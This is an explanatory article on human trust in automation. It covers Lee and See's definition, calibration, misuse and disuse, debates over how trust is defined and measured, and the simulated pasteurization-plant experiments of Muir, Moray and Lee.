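# Trust in automation: what it means, how it is set against perceived ability, and how it changes with experience

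## What trust in automation means

Trust in automation is an attitude toward machines that do part of people's work. It is how far people expect such a machine to serve their goals when they cannot be sure that it will. Automation here means any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process, such as an aircraft's autopilot, a car that keeps to its own lane or a program that suggests diagnoses. Psychologists and engineers study trust in these systems because it influences whether people use them.

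In a plant that pasteurizes juice, for example, a pump sets how fast the juice runs through a heater. If the pump runs too fast, the juice doesn't get hot enough to kill bacteria, and if it runs too slowly, the juice gets so hot that it spoils. The operator can leave the pump on automatic control or switch to manual and set the speed herself. She has to decide with juice already in the pipes and other equipment to watch, and she can't see into the controller.

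People sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), describe pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. They also describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course (for 24 hours, by Lee and See's account) until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

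### The definition and its parts

John Lee and Katrina See wrote their review to bring some order to a scattered literature. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, describe it as the most cited work on the subject. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Removing one part of this definition at a time is the easiest way to see why each is there.

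For Lee and See, an agent is a machine or another person that acts on the world on someone's behalf. Suppose the operator is counting on a cool night to keep the juice from overheating. She has a goal, she cannot be sure of the weather, and she will lose the batch if the night turns warm. But she is only predicting the weather, because it does not act on her behalf. The pump controller does, and so would a colleague. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) that compared the two kinds of agent. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand over the pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both conditions. Trust dropped quickly in both conditions when the pump began to perform badly. Trust was more closely connected with the decision to hand over when the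 partner was a machine, and the decision depended on how people thought others saw them only when they believed the partner was human. One explanation that Lewandowsky and colleagues offer is that people feel they keep the final responsibility when they delegate to a machine and share it when they delegate to a person.

An attitude is an evaluation that involves both feeling and judgement. If the previous shift left the pump on automatic and nobody told the operator, she would depend completely on the controller. It would be serving her goal, its performance would be uncertain, and she would bear the loss if it failed. But she would have no view of it, so it would be odd to say that she trusted it.

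The goal has to be hers. She may think highly of the controller in a competitor's factory, but none of her goals depend on it, and Lee and See hold that trust is not at issue in such a case. The goal also determines what she trusts the controller to do. A controller that keeps the temperature steady by running more slowly may deserve the trust of someone who wants safe juice but disappoint someone who wants to finish the order by five o'clock.

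If the controller displayed every pump speed before applying it, and the operator compared each one with a table she knew to be correct, she would have no uncertainty about what the controller was about to do and would not need to trust it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that without uncertainty and risk, certainty and control replace trust. Few real systems can be checked this completely. Lee and See argue that trust guides people when a system is too complex for them to understand completely and when events arise that no procedure covers, and that it matters less in stable work with fixed rules.

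Vulnerability means that the person has something to lose. In a practice run with water in the pipes, a bad pump speed costs nothing, and the operator can leave the controller on just to see what happens. Experimenters who want to study trust therefore have to put the risk back in. Kohn and colleagues list studies that attached performance bonuses to a pasteurization task, that gave people health advice with a patient's welfare at stake, and that had people plan convoy routes under the threat of a simulated attack. In all of these, harm could follow whether people relied on the machine or on themselves, and this is true of the pump as well, since an operator who takes over by hand can ruin the batch herself. (Lucas and colleagues use a broader definition, one of several rivals to Lee and See's, under which a person can trust a machine to complete a task without being directly vulnerable to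 it.)

### From belief to behaviour

Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to act, or a state of risk that people enter by acting. Lee and See organised these definitions using a framework that the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein had developed for behaviour in general. In this framework, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In their review's diagram, Lee and See call the corresponding steps belief formation, trust evolution, intention formation and reliance action.

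The pump operator might watch the controller hold a good speed all week, hear a colleague praise it, and come to believe that it is accurate. She grows comfortable leaving the pump to it, and this attitude is her trust. She then considers how busy she is and how well she could run the pump by hand, and forms the intention to leave it on automatic. Finally, she leaves the switch where it is, which is reliance.

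Trust comes at the second step because many other influences act after it. Workload, the effort of engaging the machine, perceived risk and self-confidence all affect the person's intention to rely on the machine. A shortage of time or a mistake in setting up the machine can then keep the person from acting on that intention. If researchers defined trust as reliance, they would have to count every one of these influences as a change in trust. An operator who left the pump on automatic because two other alarms were ringing would, by definition, have begun to trust it more. Researchers also could not ask how much trust affects reliance, which is most of what the experiments in this field set out to measure.

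People can rely on automation to different degrees. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025) gives the example of a car that can steer, control its speed and monitor its surroundings by itself under certain conditions. A driver who trusts the system will probably switch it on and also watch the road less, though how much less can vary. Lee and See treat reliance as either engaging or disengaging the machine, but they acknowledge that they do so only to keep the discussion manageable.

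People sometimes trust automation without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. As an example of the first, suppose the temperature in the heater suddenly climbs while the pump is on manual. The operator trusts the automatic controller and means to engage it, but she has only a few seconds and engaging it would take longer, so she uses the manual control. Lee and See name lack of time as a typical obstacle to reliance, along with cases where engaging the automation takes more effort than it is worth. Some researchers have therefore concluded that the machine should have final authority in emergencies.

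People may rely on automation they don't trust when they have no workable alternative. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real-world automation system, cites research on simulated pasteurization plants in which participants turned to the automatic system when they could no longer manage the plant by hand, for instance during faults. They did this even though the automation had low reliability. It is fair to infer from these circumstances that they distrusted it at that moment, so measuring their trust by how often they used it would have been misleading. Curiosity can also lead people to use automation they don't trust. Lee and See mention that Lee and Moray (1994) observed people who knowingly let performance suffer to learn how the system behaved. What people learn this way shapes their beliefs about the system, so trust and use influence each other.

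### What trust rests on

The beliefs at the start of the chain may concern what a machine does, how it works or why it was built. Lee and See call these bases performance, process and purpose, a division that Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray introduced in 1992. Lee and See match the three to ability, integrity and benevolence, the grounds for trust between people in a much-cited model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995).

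Performance covers how the machine works now and how it has worked in the past, including its reliability, predictability and ability to do the task at hand. If the pump has held a good speed on 48 of the last 50 batches, the controller's performance gives the operator a reason to trust it.

Process concerns whether the machine's algorithms suit the situation. She might learn that the controller reads the temperature at the heater's outlet and slows the pump whenever the reading falls. She can then see that this should work, but that it will go wrong if the sensor clogs. If the sensor has never clogged, she could not have learned about this problem from a record of past batches.

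Purpose concerns what the designers intended the automation to do and whether its current use fits that intent. People have less reason to trust a controller designed for apple juice when they use it for thick tomato juice.

Lucas and colleagues apply the three bases to a worker beside a robot arm on an assembly line. The worker has purpose-based trust if she believes the designers meant the arm to operate without hurting her. She has performance-based trust if she thinks the arm has the control and dexterity to avoid her, and process-based trust if she thinks its programming, such as accurate collision detection, will make it avoid her consistently. Lucas and colleagues warn that people tend to grant purpose-based trust immediately, so workers may assume a new machine will protect them from harm even though its developers never considered their safety.

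Some evidence suggests that people distinguish between the bases of trust. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, participants rated a pasteurization system on a separate scale for each basis. Changes in how well the system performed explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two, while the process ratings responded most to whether a fault was present. Lee and See also report that trust is more robust when it has several bases than when it has only one. After a controller fails, an operator who understands why has a basis for trust other than its record, which the failure has made worse.

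People can also infer one basis of trust from another. Good performance suggests a sound process, and a designer's stated intention gives people some idea of how a machine will perform before they see it run. These inferences help explain why the bases can appear in a different order with machines than with people. Between romantic partners, according to Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), trust starts from predictable behaviour and only later becomes faith. Muir and Moray (1996) found the opposite order among operators who had read a description of an automated system's purpose. Their trust began with faith and moved on to dependability and then predictability. Lee and See's explanation is that people use whatever information they have, and for a new machine they often have a manual but no record of its performance.

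Purpose is the basis of trust that is hardest to carry over from people to machines, because a pump controller, unlike a colleague, cannot wish the operator well. Lee and See argue that although automation has no intentions, it embodies those of its designers, so trust in its purpose is partly trust in the designers.

### Actual and perceived ability

All these bases work through beliefs, which can be mistaken. A machine's trustworthiness is what it can actually do for the user's goals, while its perceived ability is what the user believes it can do, and either can change without the other. Lee and See cite an experiment on false alarms by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995). False alarms tend to make people slower to respond, but a rumour that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect without making the warnings any more accurate.

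The same gap exists in people's views of themselves. Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) gave participants automation that copied the participants' own behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did. The participants still had more confidence in themselves, a preference that must have come from perception rather than any difference in ability.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust in AI systems, notes that users may misjudge how trustworthy a system is, for example when its interface does not show its full capacity.

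### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capability. Lee and See show it on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. On the diagonal, trust equals capability. Above it is overtrust, where trust exceeds capability, and below it is distrust, where trust falls short. A passenger with mild doubts about an automated car that drives safely and obeys traffic laws therefore distrusts it in this sense, even without hostility or suspicion. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) uses distrust of such a car as its example of poor calibration.

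Placing measurements on the graph is difficult. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (2024), a study of people supervising an automated system, converted each person's trust ratings into a score *s* from 0 to 100. It calculated the system's reliability *r*, also from 0 to 100, as the percentage of tasks on which the system either correctly detected something or correctly reported nothing. It defined overtrust as *s* > *r*, undertrust as *s* < *r*, and calibrated trust as *s* = *r*. The researchers note that the two quantities come from different scales, since a person who gives a rating of 70 has not predicted that the system will be right 70% of the time. They also widened the band that counted as calibrated so that more of their data would fall within it.

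Trust can also match a system's trustworthiness by coincidence. Under a stricter standard, which *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) takes from the earlier literature, trust is appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts the pump controller to the right degree because she likes its colour would not meet this standard.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With good resolution, a large difference in capability produces an equally large difference in trust. An operator whose trust has poor resolution trusts an excellent controller only slightly more than a mediocre one.

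Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. Lee and See call these functional and temporal specificity. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts individual functions or modes to different degrees, and low when they trust the whole system equally. People can make such distinctions: in the pasteurization experiments of Lee and Moray (1992) and Muir and Moray (1996), a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) applies these terms to AI systems that write code, where a programmer with high functional specificity might accept the assistant's test scripts but insist on rewriting its encryption code.

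Temporal specificity is high when trust changes with the machine's capability from moment to moment, including when circumstances change, and low when trust reflects only long-run changes in capability. If the pump controller works poorly with cold juice, an operator whose trust has high temporal specificity will trust it less on the first batch of a winter morning and more by noon, when the juice is warmer.

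### Misuse and disuse

Overtrust and distrust are attitudes. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the corresponding behaviours misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. The A320 pilots and the crew of the Royal Majesty showed misuse, and the paper-mill operators showed disuse.

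Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose that an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds by mistake in 1% of the hours without one, and that a fault occurs in one hour out of every thousand. Over a thousand hours, the alarm will sound correctly about once and wrongly about ten times. An operator who starts to ignore it will miss the real fault when it comes, but she is right that most of its alarms are false.

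Overtrust tends to produce misuse and distrust tends to produce disuse, but both behaviours can have other causes. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists one that is unrelated to trust, which is that people sometimes don't notice that both an automatic and a manual option are available. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) makes a related distinction between calibration and reliance. Calibration is the fit between trust and capability, so judging it requires independent evidence of how well the system performs, whereas an observer can record reliance directly.

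### A worked example

A hypothetical aid is right 90% of the time by day and 60% at night, with equal numbers of day and night cases. Its user expects it to be right 75% of the time at any hour.

| | Aid is right | User expects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 75% | 15 points of distrust |
| Night | 60% | 75% | 15 points of overtrust |
| All cases together | 75% | 75% | none |

On average, the user's trust is perfectly calibrated. Someone who tallied 100 day cases and 100 night cases would count 90 and 60 right answers, or 150 out of 200, and arrive at exactly 75%. But the aid's chance of being right is 90% by day and 60% at night, so the user's trust is always 15 points too low by day and 15 points too high at night. The trust has no resolution, because it stays the same across a 30-point range of capability. It also has no temporal specificity, because it doesn't change between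 day and night.

A second user might expect 95% by day and 65% at night. This person overtrusts the aid by 5 points in each case, so the average expectation is 80% against a true 75%. Comparing only the averages would wrongly rank this user below the first.

The first user's error does harm only if the user's own accuracy is between 60% and 90%. Outside that range, the same choice is best at all hours. Suppose people know their own accuracy and choose whichever option they expect to be right more often, which means comparing trust with self-confidence. A user who is right 70% of the time alone will always follow the aid, expecting it to be right 75% of the time. This is misuse at night, and it yields 75% correct overall, where following the aid only by day would yield 80%. A user who is right 80% of the time alone will never follow the aid. This is disuse by day, and it yields 80% where 85%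 was possible.

This user would benefit from learning when the aid fails, since more cases of the same kind, counted in the same way, would only confirm the figure of 75%. Lee and See cite two relevant studies. In one, pilots used a display that predicted aircraft movements, and those who knew it was only partly reliable were better able to calibrate their trust and to divide their attention between the prediction and the raw data. The other, Masalonis (2000), found that training made air traffic controllers' trust more appropriate when they used decision aids whose reliability varied with the situation.

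## Disputes over the definition and how trust is measured

Many studies of trust in automation use a definition other than Lee and See's. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, compared questionnaires that measure trust in machines. The researchers they cite variously treat trust as an attitude, a belief, an expectation, a judgement, a willingness, a feeling of confidence or reliance itself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* uses "actual trust" to mean how trustworthy the system is, which Lee and See would not call trust.

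How a study defines trust affects its results. For example, when people use a machine they distrust, a questionnaire about their attitude will show low trust, while a record of their use will suggest high trust.

### An attitude or a willingness

The main rival definition comes from research on organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not she can monitor or control them. This differs from Lee and See's definition when someone thinks well of a machine but won't use it. For example, an operator might have a high opinion of the controller but keep the pump on manual because tonight's batch is expensive. She trusts the controller by Lee and See's definition but not by the 1995 one, because she is unwilling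 to let the batch depend on it.

Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, point out that people use "trust" for both an attitude and an intention. Someone leaving home for a month may say she trusts her video security system to detect intruders, then ask a friend to check the house. Her words express an attitude, but her request shows that she doesn't intend to depend on the system. They propose calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and reserving "trust" for the intention. In their account, a person decides whether to trust a machine by weighing its perceived trustworthiness against the perceived risk.

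Mayer, Davis and Schoorman used "perceived risk" for the gains and losses that a person expects apart from her relationship with the party she might trust. Wisniewski and colleagues extend the term to every attitude that doesn't involve the machine, including a person's confidence in her own skill. In their usage, perceived risk is the range of outcomes she expects without the machine, and perceived trustworthiness is the range she expects if she uses it. For example, a driver might expect that a navigation system's detour could make her early or late, while her usual route would probably get her to work slightly early.

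Under this model, someone can judge a machine correctly and still make a bad decision about using it. Suppose a driver's usual route gets her to work on time on 80% of mornings and the navigation system's detour does so on 60%. She knows the 60% figure, but after a few bad mornings she underestimates her usual route, believing it works only half the time, so she takes the detour. Wisniewski and colleagues would call this inappropriate trust, because her usual route is actually more likely to get her there on time. Yet her trust in the navigation system matches its capability, so she is perfectly calibrated on Lee and See's graph.

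The disagreement is partly about words, since both definitions allow for an attitude that leads to an intention, but it affects how findings are interpreted. If people trust a system more after a month of use, they may think better of it, or they may only mind the risk less. *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* (Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker, 2022) lists perceived risk and the propensity to take risks as separate elements. A change in either could make someone more willing to use a machine without improving their opinion of it.

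Wisniewski and colleagues also treat the decision to trust as a yes or no, which leaves out cases in between, such as a driver who turns on lane keeping but holds the wheel just in case. They refer readers to research on decision making for how people weigh the decision.

### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers doubt that people can trust machines at all. Annette Baier (1986) distinguished trust from mere reliance. She took the possibility of betrayal as a sign of trust, and held that people can at most rely on objects. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates her distinction with a teacher who starts leaving for class when a colleague walks past the door, as he does every day at five to noon. If the colleague doesn't come one day, the teacher may be disappointed but has no reason to blame him, whereas the teacher would feel betrayed if he had promised to knock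 and then forgot.

Baier thought that trusting someone involves believing in their goodwill. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any goodwill. Later philosophers changed the requirement accordingly. Karen Jones holds that a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to act. Katherine Hawley holds that trusting people means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it. A pump controller meets none of these requirements, because it has no goodwill, doesn't treat anyone's reliance on it as a reason to act and has made no commitments.

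Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies the distinction to AI. He was responding to a European Commission expert group's proposal that people should trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan lists several components of trust between people. The person who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes that they are competent to do it, and is vulnerable to them. She also believes that they act from goodwill or because they ought to, and she may feel betrayed if they fail. Ryan accepts that people can be confident in AI and vulnerable to it, and that it can be competent. But he argues that it can't betray anyone, because it has no emotions and can't bear responsibility for what it does.

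Some theories of trust, which Ryan calls rational accounts, ignore motives and treat trust as a prediction of what the other party will do. AI meets their requirements, but Ryan thinks they describe reliance rather than trust. He worries that talk of trusting AI makes people see it as human and takes responsibility away from those who develop and use it.

By Ryan's standard, Lee and See's definition also describes reliance, since it doesn't require the agent to have a motive. Psychologists use "reliance" for a behaviour, such as leaving the pump on automatic, whereas philosophers use it for depending on something without moral expectations of it. Ryan can agree that operators' attitudes toward controllers affect how they use them, so an experiment on pump operators couldn't refute him. His argument is about what to call those attitudes and whom to hold responsible when a machine fails.

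Lee and See answer the problem of motives by arguing that trust in a machine's purpose is partly trust in its designers, who do have motives. Sanford Goldberg (2017) similarly holds that when a phone fails, its owner really feels betrayed by the company that made it. Ryan could accept this, because he objects only to the claim that people should trust the technology itself.

Nguyen argues that trust in an object often goes beyond trust in its makers. The engineers who build machine learning systems often don't understand how they work inside, and climbers deciding whether to trust an old rope care less about the manufacturer's intentions than about what the rope has been through. A controller's history matters in the same way when its temperature sensor has spent ten years in hot juice.

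Nguyen proposes a form of trust that people can have in ropes, legs and the ground, which consists of relying on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes examines the ground before every step, so she doesn't trust it even when she puts her weight on it. On a pavement she trusts the ground and thinks about other things. She would be disappointed if the mud gave way but shocked if the pavement did, and Nguyen compares the shock to feeling betrayed by one's own shaky hands or failing memory. He thinks people feel this way because they had made the object part of how they think and act. He doesn't claim that objects deserve moral blame, and he offers his account as one form of trust alongside the kind that requires an agent.

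Much of Nguyen's evidence is how people such as trail runners, war veterans and earthquake survivors use the word "trust", and he reports that philosophers who work on trust find this use bizarre. Even if they are right about the word, relying on something while checking it differs from relying on it without a thought. Lee and See's definition doesn't depend on this difference, since an operator may form a favourable view of the controller by studying it closely. After a year she may stop studying it, though she still thinks it's right 95% of the time. In Nguyen's sense her trust has grown, but a researcher who asked only how reliable she thought it was would find no change.

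### Whether trust explains more than perceived reliability

Matthew Bolton, a human factors researcher, is among those who doubt that the field needs the concept of trust. A sceptic can argue that a trust rating is useful only if it predicts something that users' estimates of the automation's performance and their own don't. Engineers can measure how often a controller works, and researchers can ask users to estimate it. An operator who thinks the controller works 95% of the time, and that she would succeed 80% of the time herself, has a good reason to leave it on.

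Sceptics of the concept of trust in automation can point to its weak link with behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed how strongly people's trust in automation correlates with how much they depend on it. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trust automation more than others don't necessarily depend on it more. Lee and See can reply that a weak correlation is to be expected because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect reliance. But this reply could explain almost any correlation, so the concept needs other support.

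Lee and See cite workplace and laboratory studies as evidence that trust affects reliance and can be measured consistently. These studies show that people tend to use the automation they trust, which would also be true if trust were just an estimate of reliability. *Understanding Is Key*, a study by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson of an automation system in real use, better addresses whether trust is more than that. Laboratory studies had consistently found that reliability and competence were the most important aspects of trust development, but in this system the strongest dimension was how well people understood the automation.

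A sceptic could still say that understanding a machine only helps people predict when it will work. To settle this, researchers would have to compare equally busy people who give the same estimates of their own ability and of the machine's reliability in each situation. If those with higher trust ratings still used the machine more, trust would explain something that perceived reliability doesn't.

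In October 2026, Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol made a different objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was justified, but she may still have decided badly, because it might have been better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

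Benk and Sokol draw on a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, people know the possible states and their consequences, or could find them out. In a large-world problem, some of the options, consequences or even goals can't be known in advance. They argue that calibration, or matching trust to trustworthiness, makes sense only in small worlds, for three reasons. It requires a way to tell whether the AI's outputs are correct. It also requires a stable standard of correctness, but an AI adviser may change what its user wants. Finally, it requires a settled list of goals and options, although working out that list is often the hardest part of the decision.

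Benk and Sokol place trust within a hierarchy of decisions. In their example, a hiker has to choose a path, decide how to choose it (such as by following a rule, taking small steps or delegating to an adviser) and work out what she is trying to achieve. Calibrated trust helps her decide whether a particular adviser is worth delegating to. Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help with the other decisions too, so that people and AI can find and discuss what is uncertain.

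Benk and Sokol also consider the reply that calibration just needs better mathematics. Guo and colleagues (2024) define reliance using statistical decision theory, with known values for each outcome and an ideal decision maker for comparison. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only when the problem is already settled. They admit that judging decisions by process is difficult, because most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after her injury. They say they don't think trust is irrelevant.

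Despite its title, the paper mainly argues about where calibration applies. Calibration makes sense for a pump, because engineers can work out its range of safe speeds, but it makes less sense for someone who asks a chatbot whether to change careers. Lee himself has criticised the field's focus on calibration. Chiou and Lee (2023) write in *Trusting Automation* that much research has aimed to calibrate trust and has neglected the relational side of working with increasingly capable automation.

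### Asking people about their trust

The simplest measure is a single question, such as "How much do you trust this system?", answered on a numbered scale. It takes a few seconds, so researchers can repeat it after every trial to track changes in trust. But each participant decides what "trust" means, and the answer doesn't show whether they are thinking of the machine's record, how it works, or who made it. Wisniewski and colleagues note that such a question captures an attitude, so it can't show whether the person is willing to depend on the machine.

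Some researchers use two measures. Lee and Moray (1994) asked about trust and self-confidence, while Lewicki and colleagues (1998) called for measuring trust and distrust separately. Razin and Feigh say that researchers have validated and replicated both approaches many times, but that neither reveals much about what trust consists of.

Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) developed one of the best-known longer questionnaires from data on the words people associate with trust. It has 12 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Some express trust, for instance that the system is dependable, and others express distrust, for instance that it is deceptive or behaves in an underhanded way. The distrust items fit awkwardly with machines. A participant may reject them because she thinks a pump controller can't deceive anyone, whether or not she expects it to work.

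Another of the 12 statements is "I am familiar with the system", which is a problem for anyone studying whether familiarity changes trust. If a user's rating of this statement rises from 1 to 7 over a month and her other 11 ratings stay the same, her average score rises by half a point. She will appear to trust the system more even though her opinion of it hasn't changed.

Other questionnaires also mix trust with its possible causes. Wisniewski and colleagues cite a scale that includes both "The algorithm helps me achieve my goals", which expresses an attitude, and "I understand what the algorithm should do", which may only contribute to an attitude.

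Researchers often report a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to show that a questionnaire is consistent. In its standardised form, for *k* questions whose answers have an average correlation of *r* with one another, it is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the average correlation between questions is *r* = 0.3, three questions give an alpha of about 0.56 and 12 give about 0.84. Razin and Feigh recommend at least 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one, so a questionnaire that falls short can reach either threshold just by adding questions of the same quality. They also warn that a very high value may only mean that the questions repeat one another. A consistent questionnaire may still measure the wrong thing, such as how much people like new technology.

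People can also fill in a trust questionnaire about a system they have never used. For *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 711 people about police use of facial recognition and 227 about biometric payment. Respondents watched a two-to-four-minute video about the technology, then rated nine statements about its competence, benevolence, risks, and legal and other protections. Beltrão and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different contexts, and they describe the result as a propensity to trust before any interaction. A high score therefore can't show how the same person would treat the system after it misidentified them.

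### Observing what people do

Measuring trust through behaviour avoids asking people to interpret the word "trust". The usual measure is how often a participant's final answer agrees with the machine's. But people can agree with a machine without relying on it, because they may have reached the same answer themselves. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for the participant's own answer before showing the machine's, then counting how often she changes her answer when the two differ. However, someone who has already committed to an answer may be more reluctant to change it.

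Researchers can also record how often people check the machine, for example by opening the data behind a recommendation. This is the behavioural measure closest to Nguyen's idea of trust, because it can distinguish a cautious user from an unquestioning one even if both accept every recommendation. But people also check because their employer requires it or they want to learn, and they stop checking when they are busy. Everett, Claessens and colleagues therefore distinguish trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*.

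Laboratory tasks make behaviour even harder to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trusting as risking the loss of what we entrust to others. A student who classifies pictures for an hour may be unsure whether the aid is right, but she loses little if it's wrong. She may accept all its advice to finish early, which looks like overtrust, or reject advice for fun. A bonus for correct answers gives her something to lose, though much less than a patient or an airline passenger has. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers often examine trust in AI too narrowly and should use more naturalistic methods.

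### Scoring calibration

To score calibration, researchers need to measure trust and, separately, what the machine can do. Trust ratings and reliability are on different scales, so researchers can instead ask people how many of the next 100 cases the aid will get right. Their answers estimate reliability but leave out anything else that trust includes.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so researchers should score each condition separately. If *t* is the accuracy that a user expects in a condition, *r* is the aid's actual accuracy there, *n* is the number of cases in that condition and *N* is the total number of cases, the average error is

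error = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*t* − *r*|

In the earlier example of an aid that works better by day than at night, the user who always expects 75% has an error of ½ × 15 + ½ × 15 = 15 points. The user who expects 95% by day and 65% at night has an error of 5 points.

An agreement rate can't replace this calculation. Suppose an aid answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Four hypothetical users respond as follows.

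| User | Accepts right answers (of 80) | Accepts wrong answers (of 20) | Agreement rate | User's final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Ben | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68% |
| Carla | 60 | 20 | 80% | 60% |
| Dev | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |

Ana, Ben and Carla all agree with the aid 80% of the time, which matches its reliability. But Ana rejects exactly the wrong answers, Ben accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and Carla rejects only right ones. Dev does better than Ben and Carla by accepting everything, although this looks like overtrust. If he can't tell when the aid is wrong and would get less than 80% right alone, accepting everything is his best policy.

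If researchers record each person's own answer before showing the aid's, they can calculate two more informative rates. One is how often people switch to the aid's answer when they were wrong and it was right. The other is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the aid was wrong. A low switching rate suggests disuse, and a low keeping rate suggests misuse. But both rates depend on knowing afterwards who was right, so a user who sensibly follows an aid that is right 80% of the time will appear to have misused it whenever it was wrong and she had been right.

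Another method is to change how trustworthy the system is and see whether people respond. Benk and Sokol describe this as the typical test of appropriate trust, with reliance as the usual measure. For instance, one group might use an aid that is 60% accurate and another an aid that is 90% accurate. If both groups follow the advice equally often, their reliance has no resolution, whatever the agreement rate.

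All these methods need a figure for the machine's performance. Beltrão and colleagues also asked respondents to describe their trust in words, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it". They treat complete trust as a sign of possible overtrust and recommend moderate to high trust in general. This may be a sensible warning, but they had no measure of how well the systems worked, and even moderate trust in a facial recognition system that is usually wrong would be overtrust.

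## Process-control simulations and the Lee and Moray account

Many of the basic findings about trust in automation come from experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray used such a simulation to test a theory of how trust in machines develops. John Lee and Moray then used one to study why operators sometimes leave a pump to its automatic controller and sometimes run it by hand. They argued that operators compare their trust in the controller with their confidence in themselves.

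### Muir's theory

Muir began with trust between people and asked how much of it carries over to machines. She borrowed from Bernard Barber (1983) the idea of trust as a set of expectations. People expect the natural and moral order to persist, others to be competent in their roles, and others to meet their responsibilities, even when this means putting someone else's interests first. For example, a patient who trusts a surgeon expects her to operate well and not to recommend an operation just to earn the fee.

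Muir also drew on Rempel, Holmes and Zanna's account of trust in couples, which grows from predictability to dependability to faith. Dependability is a judgement about what a partner is like rather than about particular things the partner has done. Faith lets people count on each other in situations they have never faced together.

Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes how Muir crossed the two ideas to make a grid, shown here with examples for a milk pump.

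| Expectation | Predictability (its acts) | Dependability (its character) | Faith (its future) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Slower milk has come out hotter on every run | The plant obeys physical laws | It will still obey them next year |
| Competence | The pump has run at the requested speed every time | The pump is an accurate machine | It will stay accurate in conditions it has never met |
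| Responsibility | The pump has kept the tank from emptying on every run | The pump does the job its designers gave it | It will go on doing that job |

Muir also wrote trust as a sum, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, reproduce:

trust = expected persistence + expected competence + expected responsibility

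Suppose an operator scores one pump 0 for competence and 10 for responsibility, and another pump 5 for both. If trust is a simple sum and persistence is the same, the two pumps get the same total, even though the operator would have little reason to rely on a pump that can't move the milk. Muir proposed another version for testing, which gives each expectation its own weight and also adds the products of the expectations. The product of competence and responsibility is 0 for the first pump and 25 for the second, so this version can give them different totals.

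Muir predicted that trust in an unfamiliar machine would develop as it does between partners, from predictability to dependability to faith. She and Moray also expected competence to matter more than responsibility, which is plausible because a pump has no interests of its own to set aside.

### The simulated plant

Muir and Moray's simulated plant processed raw milk. Jieun Lee reprogrammed it for her own experiments and describes it in detail. Milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a three-way valve. The valve sends milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius to the output vat, cooler milk back to the main vat for another pass, and hotter milk, which has burned, to a waste vat. The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible while keeping about 500 litres in the main vat. If the main vat runs empty, the plant shuts down.

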